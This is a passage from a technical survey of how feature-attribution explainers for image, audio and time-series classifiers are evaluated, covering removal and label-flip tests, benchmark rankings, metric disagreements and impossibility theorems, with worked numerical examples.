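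The team trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They compared the plain gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and an edge detector. In each of 10,000 pictures, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels with the dataset's mean or with random colours. Alpha was highest, at 0.48, when they replaced the most relevant pixels first and used the mean as fill. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked low on most pictures, and to 0.13 when they also used random colours instead of the mean.

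These values are low, but 0.65 is a demanding threshold here. Suppose there are only two explainers, and A beats B on a share p of the photographs. Two photographs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the chance level is ½, so

α = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

A would have to win on about 90% of the photographs to reach an alpha of 0.65. Winning on 80% gives only 0.36, although with 10,000 photographs A would clearly be better on average. An average ranking can therefore be reliable when alpha is low, but it is then a poor guide to which of two heatmaps is better for one particular photograph, which is what a doctor looking at a single scan needs to know.

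More seriously, the ranking of the explainers reversed when the team removed the least relevant pixels first. When the mean replaced the removed pixels, gradient times input fell from first place to last. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was now one of the two best. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and overwriting those areas removes little information. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP also produce negative attributions, so "least relevant first" starts with the pixels that count against the class. Removing those pixels should raise the network's confidence, but it was already above 99% on 59% of the pictures and had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 pictures with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than a random order.

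In the paper, the areas from the two removal orders had a rank correlation of 0.77 across pictures for DeepSHAP. A good explanation should have a large area in one order and a small one in the other. If the correlation uses the areas as the paper defines them, this positive correlation means that DeepSHAP tended to do well by one measure on the pictures where it did badly by the other. This is probably because the network's score for some pictures drops easily, whatever the tester removes.

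The paper presents these results only as an illustration from one small network. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to 14 metrics and eight datasets in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*. They also found that the metrics seemed to measure different properties, and that results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another.

### Seventeen explainers and twenty metrics

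In 2024, Klein, Lüth and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, with 17 explainers, 20 metrics and 7,560 combinations of explainer, metric, network and data. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, and most of those remove or alter parts of the input. The table gives some of the explainers' ranks on images under these eleven metrics, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst).

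| Explainer | Average rank | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 1 | 12 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 1 | 11 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 1 | 13 |
| LRP Attention | 7.5 | 1 | 17 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 3 | 12 |
| Plain gradient | 10.7 | 6 | 15 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 1 | 16 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 9 | 17 |

LRP Attention, a version of LRP for transformers, could rank first or last depending on which of these metrics was used. LIME came last under both insertion and deletion, although it had led the flip test on photographs with SLIC segments.

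Klein and colleagues also tested whether the ranks an explainer received from the eleven metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. Across nine combinations of image dataset and network, this was true in 44% of cases on average. For Expected Gradients it was true in all nine, and for occlusion in none. With only eleven ranks, the test can easily miss real agreement, so the other 56% of cases do not prove that the metrics disagreed.

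The paper recommends Expected Gradients as a first choice and describes it as consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. This method, which the deepfake study called GradientSHAP, averages integrated gradients over many baselines. The tables support the recommendation for images but not for point clouds, which record a three-dimensional shape as a set of points. On point clouds, the method's average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the midpoint.

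Klein and colleagues propose using many metrics to reduce the influence of any single one, and reporting both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. This is sensible, but it can't correct a flaw that most of the metrics share, such as an unnatural fill. The benchmark also leaves out artificial reference maps, such as random ones, so a good rank doesn't show that an explainer beats chance.

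Klein's team found in their benchmark that rankings usually carried over between datasets and networks, which seems to contradict Gevaert and colleagues. The choice of datasets may explain the difference. Klein's team limits the claim to data of similar size and character, whereas Gevaert and colleagues used eight datasets that varied in size.

### Explanations that explain nothing

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues added three dummy explanations to nine real explainers: random scores, an edge detector and a fixed bright spot in the middle of the picture. None of the dummies uses the network, so a good faithfulness metric should rank all three near the bottom. The team ran 14 metrics, six of them for faithfulness, on 2,000 pictures each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

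No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummy explanations low on every network and dataset. Two removal tests, one for single pixels and one for square patches, ranked random scores highly on ResNet-50. Another metric, which checks whether the class probability rises as the tester adds more important pixels, ranked the bright spot best on one dataset and worst on another.

The random map is the clearest failure because it contains no information about the picture or the network. The bright spot is a less clear case, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and a spot there may legitimately beat a poor explainer.

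Dummy explanations also reveal weaknesses in other kinds of metric. A map that always highlights the same spot gets a perfect score on stability metrics, which measure how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. Random scores do well in checks that randomise the network's weights and look for a change in the map, because random scores change every time anyway.

To compare metrics, Stassin and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

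τ = (p − q) / (p + q),

where p is the number of pairs of explainers that two metrics put in the same order and q the number they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.9 means agreement on 95% of pairs. With black as the fill, no two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly on every network and dataset. By contrast, two metrics of how concise a map is had a tau between 0.94 and 1.0, so using both adds almost nothing.

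Changing the fill could alter a ranking as much as changing the metric. The correlation between rankings with different fills was sometimes below 0.2 for the pixel removal test but always above 0.85 for the patch removal test. Removing patches may therefore make a ranking less sensitive to the fill, though this result comes from one network. The patch removal test still gave misleading results for random scores.

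### Choosing the settings that choose the winner

If the best-scoring explainer changes between reasonable settings, a researcher can look for the settings that favour a particular explainer. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) demonstrated this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a deletion test in which lower scores are better.

| Explainer | Fill: uniform noise | Fill: blur |
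|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Changing the fill from noise to blur changes the top-ranked method from the plain gradient to LRP. Both fills are common, so a reader who saw results for only one would have no reason to doubt the ranking.

*Back to the Baseline* derives a similar effect for linear models. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion all achieve the best possible deletion score with one fill, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad achieve it with another.

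Wickstrøm and colleagues tried 18 combinations of settings, varying the fill (three options), the step size (three options) and whether or not they rescaled the attributions. On small chest X-rays, each of the three explainers came first under some settings. On ImageNet, where they used only 100 pictures, the plain gradient stayed first in all the searches they report, but its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.8 points to 0.5.

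To address this, they rank the explainers under every combination of settings and average the ranks. They then divide by the number of explainers, which gives a scale where 0 is best. Across all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41. The ranks varied too much to separate LRP from Kernel SHAP. The plain gradient also had the worst average on ImageNet, which suggests that it ranked poorly under settings the searches had not selected.

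Averaging makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result, but someone still has to decide which settings to include, and a bad setting counts as much as a good one. Black is a poor fill for MNIST, for instance, because the background is already black. The paper acknowledges that a poorly chosen list could make manipulation easier. Publishing each setting's result alongside the average would let readers judge the choice of settings.

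### A test that works for one class

An average can also hide differences between classes. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) ran removal tests on four sets of sensor recordings. Their score is the area between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, so higher is better.

On FordB, a dataset of engine noise with two classes, the scores for the better explainers varied widely in class 1, and many were clearly positive. In class 0 they were almost all close to zero, whichever of six standard fills the team used. The usual average mixes the two classes, so Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty:

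adjusted score = (s₀ + s₁)/2 − |s₁ − s₀|/2,

where s₀ and s₁ are the average scores in the two classes. When the classes are equally large, this is simply the lower of the two. On the related dataset FordA, occlusion had an average score of 0.205 on one network with zeros as the fill, but an adjusted score of −0.001. It must therefore have scored about 0.41 in one class and almost nothing in the other.

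The score then depends largely on the mix of classes in the test set. The same explainer would score about 0.37 if 90% of the recordings came from the responsive class, but 0.04 if only 10% did.

Baer and colleagues suspect that the network associates certain fill values with one class, so that filling a recording of that class with those values would support the prediction instead of weakening it. Their tests with constant fills partly support this, because negative values mostly gave worse adjusted scores than moderate positive ones. But class 0 on FordB hardly responded to any standard fill, which would also be consistent with the network predicting that class by default, without particular evidence for it. The translation network may have defaulted to masculine forms in the same way.

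Both explanations could also account for an older result the paper cites. Schlegel and colleagues tried 16 fills on time series and found that, on most datasets, no fill changed more than 60% of labels.

### Explainers built to score well

Several explainers from 2026 optimise the removal scores directly. AHA, by Schinagl and colleagues, is a second neural network that produces a heatmap in one step. Training it is difficult because deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the attributions. A tiny change in an attribution usually leaves the order unchanged, so there is no gradient to train on. The team uses a soft ordering, in which each region can partly occupy several ranks, so that it can train the explainer to minimise the deletion area minus the insertion area.

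Ra-NEM, by Møller and colleagues, uses the internal representations of the network it explains. In each training step, it keeps a random number of the highest-scored pixels and fills the rest with zeros, blur or noise. It then adjusts the map to raise the probability of the predicted class. Averaging over many steps approximates the area under the curve.

Other methods search separately for each picture. A greedy search first finds the region that alone gives the highest score, then the best region to add to it, and so on. With 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the network. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that the best set of regions may not contain the best single region. Their method, TRACE, tries many random sets of a fixed size, keeps the best ones, and makes the regions in those sets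 more likely to be chosen in the next round. In one example, starting the greedy search from a set found this way raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889.

The table compares optimised explainers with two others on ViT-B/16. MDA is an older method that also optimises removal scores for each picture. For the last two columns, the tester multiplies each picture by its heatmap, which darkens the parts with low scores. These columns give the average percentage drop in the class probability and the percentage of pictures for which the probability rises.

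| Explainer | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Average drop (low is good) | Probability rises (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 | 45.6 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5 | 43.5 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 | 13.3 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 | 36.8 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5 | 42.3 |

The refinement steps use the same removal scores to adjust AHA to the picture being explained. With these steps, AHA has the best deletion and insertion areas, but TIS, which wasn't trained on the removal scores, is still better in the last two columns. MDA does much worse there. Darkening depends on the size of the attributions as well as their order, and it favours maps that mark a lot of the picture, so these results don't prove that the optimised maps are less faithful.

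Ra-NEM had the best average difference between insertion and deletion scores over four networks, at 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three of them but fifth on VGG16, with 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE. Removing the input in Ra-NEM's order changed the label after 17% was removed on ResNet-50 and 21% on ConvNeXt, compared with 24% and 44% in RISE's order.

The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A search for high scores might find a few patches that the network classifies as a bird when they are surrounded by black, even if it relied on something else in the intact photograph. Schinagl and colleagues say that optimising single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the particular network, so they train on larger regions, vary the grid at random and penalise isolated peaks. They also report good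 results on ROAD and two other tests, but concede that deletion and insertion are only proxies for quality.

Møller and colleagues reply that if these curves are a good measure of faithfulness, it is principled to optimise them. They add that Ra-NEM trains with three fills and random amounts of removal, so it can't specialise in one version of the test. They also point to its good results on stability, the number of pixels needed to change the label, and a check that randomises the network's weights.

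Using several fills is a good answer to the charge that Ra-NEM exploits one fill. The other results are weaker evidence. Counting the pixels needed to change the label is itself a removal test, and the fixed bright spot shows that a map can be perfectly stable and useless. The randomisation check is also easy for Ra-NEM to pass. If Ra-NEM had merely learned to find the main object from the network's internal representations, randomising the weights would scramble those representations and change the map just as much as if it were faithful.

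Ra-NEM and the unrefined AHA also predict which parts of a picture matter from what mattered in their training pictures, without testing the picture itself. Møller and colleagues think this is why Ra-NEM sometimes marks the wrong area. A harder test would be a network with a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the explainer's training pictures. RISE could find such a trigger because it tests the actual picture, but a trained explainer might mark the animal in the photograph instead, as it had learned to do. Neither team lists such a test among its evaluations.

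## What a low or high flip rate can mean

For each input, the label flip test records only whether the label changes. Quite different situations can lead to the same result, so the flip rate alone does not measure how good an explainer is.

Praher and colleagues assume that if LIME's segments explain the new label, adding the perturbation in those segments alone should produce it. When it doesn't, LIME may have missed the segments that mattered. But the cause may also be spread over more than k segments, the segments may produce the label only in combination, or LIME may have correctly measured something other than what this test checks.

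### A correct explanation that flips nothing

A correct explanation can fail the test. Suppose a network adds up four segments' support for a new label and switches to that label when the total rises above 0.

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | −2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Change made by the attack | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Attacked input | −1.5 | 3.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1 |
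| Total if only this segment of the attacked input is blank | 2.5 | −2.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | |
| Total if only this segment of the clean input has its attacked value | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.8 | |

The explainer is occlusion, which replaces one segment of the attacked input at a time with a fill that contributes 0 to the total. Replacing segment 2 lowers the total from 1 to −2.1 and restores the original label. No other segment has this effect, so occlusion correctly ranks segment 2 first. But adding only segment 2's perturbation to the clean input raises the total from −1 to −0.9, which doesn't flip the label, so occlusion fails the test at k = 1. Adding only segment 3's perturbation would raise the total to 0.2 and flip the label.

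Occlusion compares segment 2 with a blank, while the flip test compares it with its clean version. Segment 2 supports the new label more than any other segment does. But it gave that label almost as much support before the attack, when the network still chose the old one, so it can't account for the change in label.

LIME would fail in the same way. Because this network is exactly additive, LIME with the same fill would give each segment its attacked value as a weight. Its fidelity score would be a perfect 1 and its weights would add up to the network's output, so an explanation can pass both checks and still flip nothing. Sarpong and Commey note that some evaluations check only whether attributions add up like this, and that explainers with this property built in pass trivially.

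Adding all the segments with positive attributions flips the label here, because segments 2 and 3 together raise the total to 0.3. But this selection leaves out segment 1, where the attack made its second-largest change. Segment 1 still counts against the new label, though less than it did before the attack.

Praher and colleagues also tested LIME on only the largest pieces of the perturbation to answer the objection that the cause might be spread out. That test rules out a spread-out cause but not a mismatch between the two comparisons, as the earlier example of the violin phrase showed.

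Different combinations of clean input and perturbation can produce the same attacked input, which is a further difficulty for an explainer that receives only the attacked input. Suppose the clean values had been −1.7, 1.3, −0.1 and −0.9, and the attack had added 0.2, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The attacked input would be the same as before, but now only segment 2's perturbation would flip the label on its own. The explainer has to give the same ranking in both cases, so at k = 1 it must fail in at least one of them. Real attacks do leave some clues about the perturbation, because they follow the network's gradients.

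*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) argues that a metric can reasonably evaluate an explainer only if the metric and the explainer have compatible goals. By that standard, the flip test is a fair test of the claim that certain segments changed the label, but a poor test of the claim that the network would lose the label without them. A user could easily read a LIME explanation as either claim.

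### When k segments cannot be enough

If an attack adds 0.1 in each of 20 segments and the clean total is −1, the label flips only after the tester has added 11 pieces. Adding any three leaves the total at −0.7, so even a perfect explainer would have a flip rate of zero at k = 3.

Repeated evidence in an ordinary image can cause the same problem, as it did with sound. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes this problem in satellite and aerial scenes, where removing a few highly scored pixels may not measurably change the output.

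Segments that affect the output only in combination are harder to deal with. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from lending, where US law requires creditors to state their main reasons for refusing credit. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

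Shapley averaging splits the joint effect evenly and gives each interacting factor 2, so the top two reasons are late payments and inquiries. But correcting only the credit history would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of those two.

Now suppose the lender refuses applicants who score above 3.5. This applicant scores 9.5, and a clean record would score 0. The table shows what happens when a tester adds two factors to the clean record or removes them from the full one.

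| Two factors chosen | Score after adding them | Refused? | Score after removing them | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Short history, heavy credit use | 4 | Yes | 5.5 | Yes |
| Short history, late payments | 3 | No | 2.5 | No |
| Short history, inquiries | 2.5 | No | 3 | No |

Replacing "short history" with "heavy credit use" in the last two rows gives the same numbers. To pass both tests, a pair of factors would have to cause a refusal when added and prevent one when removed. No pair does both, so every two-factor explanation fails one of the tests, however good the explainer is.

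A single score per feature can't fully describe such joint effects. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure the mismatch with an insertion error,

|f(x_S) − f(0) − Σ_{i∈S} α_i|,

where x_S keeps only the features in the set S and sets the rest to zero, and αᵢ is the contribution of feature i. Take f = x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Inserting either feature alone has no effect, while inserting both raises the output by 1. The three errors are |α₁|, |α₂| and |1 − α₁ − α₂|, and they always add up to at least 1. If the pair has one joint score instead, all three errors can be zero.

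You et al. prove a lower bound of this kind for larger functions and find that the total error grows exponentially with the number of features. The average error per set of features can still stay small, because the total is summed over every possible set and the number of sets doubles with each new feature. The theorem shows that single scores can't be exact when features interact, but not how much this matters for a trained network.

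For sound, the success of the random-forest explainer in the tests by Bolaños and colleagues suggests that it does matter.

### How a random choice can reach 100%

A high flip rate can come from a faithful explanation or from an easy test. In the next table, every piece of the perturbation has the same effect, so any three segments work equally well.

| Situation | Segments | Clean total | Each piece adds | Total after adding any three | Flip rate at k = 3 |
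|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0% |
| Stronger attack | 20 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Narrower margin | 20 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Larger segments | 5 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100% |

A disruptive fill can do the same in a removal test. If an input has a total of 1 and each blank segment lowers it by 0.4 regardless of what it replaced, removing any three segments takes the total to −0.2. The rate doesn't depend on the explainer in any of these cases, so neither the 0% nor the 100% is evidence about the explainer's quality.

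Random choice can also do well if several segments are each enough to flip the label. If one segment out of 20 is enough, three random segments include it 15% of the time. With two such segments, the random rate is 28%, with five it is 60%, and with ten it is 89%. It reaches 100% with 18, because any three segments must then include at least one of them. (This assumes that the other added pieces don't cancel the effect.)

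LIME's flip rates of 21 to 53% on the singing detector are in the range that random choice would reach if one to five segments per excerpt could each flip the label alone. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because most excerpts may have had no such segment. Under the spectrogram attack, the largest single piece flipped the label of only 52 excerpts, apparently out of about 320. However, three random pieces can together flip a label that none of them could flip alone.

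High flip rates also don't show that the marked segments contain anything the network has learned to recognise. Wang and Wang reversed the usual attack, making tiny changes to ImageNet pictures to push the predictions of untrained networks with random weights towards the correct labels. VGG-16's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 99.96%, and two other networks reached about 65%. Labels can therefore be easy to flip even when a network has learned nothing.

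In a removal test on a trained VGG-16, Wang and Wang found that masking pixels in random order lowered accuracy and class scores faster than masking them in Grad-CAM's order. They do not conclude that the random order is a better explanation. Scattered masked pixels may disrupt the network more than masked pixels grouped together, so a fair random comparison should mask regions similar in shape to those Grad-CAM selects.

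### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

Many measures of faithfulness use scores instead of labels, which avoids the problem of the threshold. They can still contradict each other. Infidelity, a measure from 2019, checks how well the attributions predict changes in the network's score:

INFD(φ) = E_I[(φᵀI − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²].

Here φ is the list of attributions, and I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. The product φᵀI is the drop in the score predicted from the attributions, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Zero is the best possible value.

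Infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes. In the four-segment example, each segment counts as 1 while it has its attacked value and 0 once the tester replaces it. The tester replaces one segment at a time, each equally often. Occlusion's attributions are −1.5, 3.1, 0.2 and −0.8. If the tester replaces each segment with a blank, the attributions equal the actual drops, so the infidelity is 0. If the tester uses the clean segment instead, the actual drops are 0.5, 0.1, 1.2 and 0.2, so the infidelity is (4 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3.75.

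Shanklin and colleagues prove that the measures can disagree even when the fill stays the same. They compare infidelity with two measures that use only the highest-ranked features. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only those features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when the tester removes them. A good explanation therefore has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

The proof uses a function with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three lists of attributions for this output, using the top two features to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

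| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The first explanation predicts all the single removals perfectly, but its top two features, 1 and 2, are the worst pair to keep and the worst pair to remove. If the label requires a score above 5.5, keeping only these features loses the label, with a score of 1, and removing them preserves it, with a score of 6. The first explanation therefore fails both label tests despite its perfect infidelity score, while the other two pass both.

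Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements come from ambiguity in the explanations, not from measurement error. An explanation is faithful only if it makes an accurate claim about the network, but a list of attributions doesn't specify the claim. It could be a prediction of score changes, a ranking, or a set of features that is supposed to be enough for the label. A researcher has to choose one and justify the choice by how people will use the explanation.

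This convincingly explains why different measures can all be reasonable. The constructed function shows that reversals are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are on real networks. The benchmark by Klein and colleagues is better evidence of that, because one explainer in it could rank first or last depending on the metric.

The flip test is closest to a sufficiency test, but it adds the marked parts to a clean input instead of a blank one. It works well for finding what an attack changed, but finding which parts of an ordinary recording support the label "sing" requires a different comparison.

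### What attributions cannot reveal about a network

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attributions can be no better than guessing for certain questions about a network. The theorems cover explainers with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the output minus its average over a baseline:

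Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where X comes from the baseline, which may be a single black picture or a whole dataset. Linearity means that if the network is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley averaging, have both properties. The paper treats the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME as local methods. Its main theorem doesn't cover these methods, so it can't explain LIME's low flip rates.

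The question in the theorem is how the network's output behaves when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value. A user might want to know whether the output rises or falls. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values more than δ away.
- The possible networks include ones that behave in any way the user is considering close to the input and are piecewise linear farther away. Reasonably large networks of ReLUs meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

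Under these assumptions, any rule for answering the question from the attributions satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports the behaviour's absence. Each is taken at its lowest value across the possible networks. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so a rule based on the attributions is not guaranteed to do better than chance.

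An input can have the same attribution in two networks that respond differently to a small change in it. For example, networks A and B each take one input, x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. A outputs x, while B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in both networks, because both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. But a small increase in x from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours that meet their assumptions, and they extend the result to groups of features, which would include segments.

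The plain gradient does better on one narrow task. When the changes are small enough, it can perfectly distinguish networks that are sensitive to a feature from those that are not. This is consistent with its good results when Nieradzik and colleagues undid changes of a single brightness level.

We may learn little about trained networks from a worst case over all possible ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each dataset and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. On tabular data, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, while the local methods sometimes did better. On images, all five methods were close to guessing.

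The image result is weak evidence about segments, because each test changed only one pixel and the team sampled only ten pixels per picture. Changing one pixel usually has very little effect on an image network, but a segment contains thousands of pixels, and their effects can add up to a clear signal.

Changing the baseline for integrated gradients may get around the theorem for flip tests. With a black picture as the baseline, most pixels meet the theorem's first assumption. If the clean picture is used instead, every baseline value lies within ε of the attacked value, so the assumption fails for changes of size ε and the theorem no longer rules out a useful answer. In the four-segment example, a clean baseline would give attributions of 0.5, 0.1, 1.2 and 0.2 and put segment 3 first.

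Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question, then running the network many times to answer it directly. Someone who wants to know which segments flip a label would therefore try the segments. An explainer is useful here only if it finds those segments in fewer runs or helps with inputs that have no clean version.

### From attacked inputs to ordinary ones

Hoedt and colleagues defend their use of unusual inputs by pointing to the claim that LIME can faithfully explain the predictions of any classifier. They write, "Our counterexamples disprove such universal statements concerning explanation methods." The attacked inputs don't have to be typical to disprove a universal claim.

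This defence works if the failures are failures of faithfulness, but the four-segment example shows that a failed flip isn't enough to establish that. The defence also can't support the same paper's broader conclusion that explainers have difficulty finding the relevant parts of an input whatever the task or network. That is also a general claim, so it requires evidence that attacked inputs resemble ordinary ones in the ways that matter.

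There are some reasons to expect the results to carry over. The network has the same weights in both cases, and LIME follows the same procedure whether or not someone has altered the input. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, also points out that the same calculation can produce an adversarial example or a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Both come from searching for the input x′ that minimises

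d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y).

The first term measures how far x′ is from the original, the second measures how far the output is from the desired result y, and λ sets their relative weight.

In Freiesleben's example, a bank's system refuses a loan that it would have approved if the applicant had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer loan. It would also have approved the loan if the applicant had falsely claimed to own two more pets. The false claim would trick the system, but only because the system uses the number of pets in its decision, and a faithful explanation should show that. An adversarial perturbation likewise reveals something true about a network.

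The flip rate may not show what the network usually relies on. Freiesleben reports an early theory that adversarial examples lie mostly in regions where real data are very rare. If so, an explainer could do badly on adversarial examples but well on ordinary photographs. A successful attack may also leave the output close to the threshold, where small differences between segments decide the label. Kitłowski and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a sound can shift a heatmap while the label stays the same, so an attack meant to change the label might also disturb the explanation.

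The type of cause matters. LIME found lines drawn on a spectrogram much more easily than adversarial perturbations, and ordinary singing may be more like the drawn lines because it leaves large, visible patterns. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (Göpfert et al.) leaves to future work the question of whether explanations of adversarial examples differ systematically from those of correctly classified inputs.

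One could test this on the singing detector with songs whose vocals are on a separate track. The difference between the spectrograms with and without vocals would replace the adversarial perturbation. A tester would use LIME to explain the label "sing" for the full mix, add the vocal difference to the instrumental version only in LIME's top three segments, and check whether the label changes. A much higher flip rate than with adversarial perturbations would suggest that the earlier results are weak evidence about LIME's explanations of ordinary singing.

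### Controls that separate the readings

The most informative control is to run the explainer with the same comparison the test uses. LIME could fill hidden segments with their clean values instead of the mean, and integrated gradients could use the clean input as its baseline. If the flip rate then rises sharply, the earlier low rate was mostly due to the explainer using a different comparison from the test. If the rate stays low even though some other choice of k segments would flip the label, the explainer is failing to identify the segments responsible for the label.

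A tester can also restore the clean values in the marked segments of the attacked input. The table shows how the result helps to interpret cases where adding those segments did not flip the label.

| Clean values restore the old label? | Blanks restore the old label? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | The attack needed these segments, but they need help from others |
| No | Yes | The network needs these segments for the new label, but the attack changed something else |
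| No | No | The explainer missed the cause, or the cause is spread over more than k segments |

Trying every set of k segments would distinguish between the two readings in the bottom row and show how often a random choice succeeds. Testing segments alone and in pairs can also reveal joint effects. If two segments each raise the score by 0.1 alone but by 0.8 together, then 0.6 of the increase comes from combining them.

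Random choices should match the explainer's in the number of pixels and the size of the perturbation as well as in the number of segments. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a similar problem in tests of language models. Those tests keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution, so an explainer with higher scores keeps more words and can look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share π:

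(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π,

where sᵢ is the score of word i and m is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 keep 60% of the words on average, and an α of about 3.4 lowers that to 30%. With this correction, no explainer dominated their measure of sufficiency.

Another check, used in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), is to compare the map for the target class with a map for another class chosen at random. If the two are nearly identical, the explainer may be marking whatever stands out in the picture, and a high flip rate could come from large or central segments. The check is less useful for a detector with a single output, because evidence for "sing" is also evidence against "no sing".

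Testers should record the network's score as well as its label, and report flip rates separately for inputs with narrow and wide margins. An explainer that beats matched random choices only on narrow-margin inputs may be finding segments that can change a close decision but missing the main evidence for a confident one.
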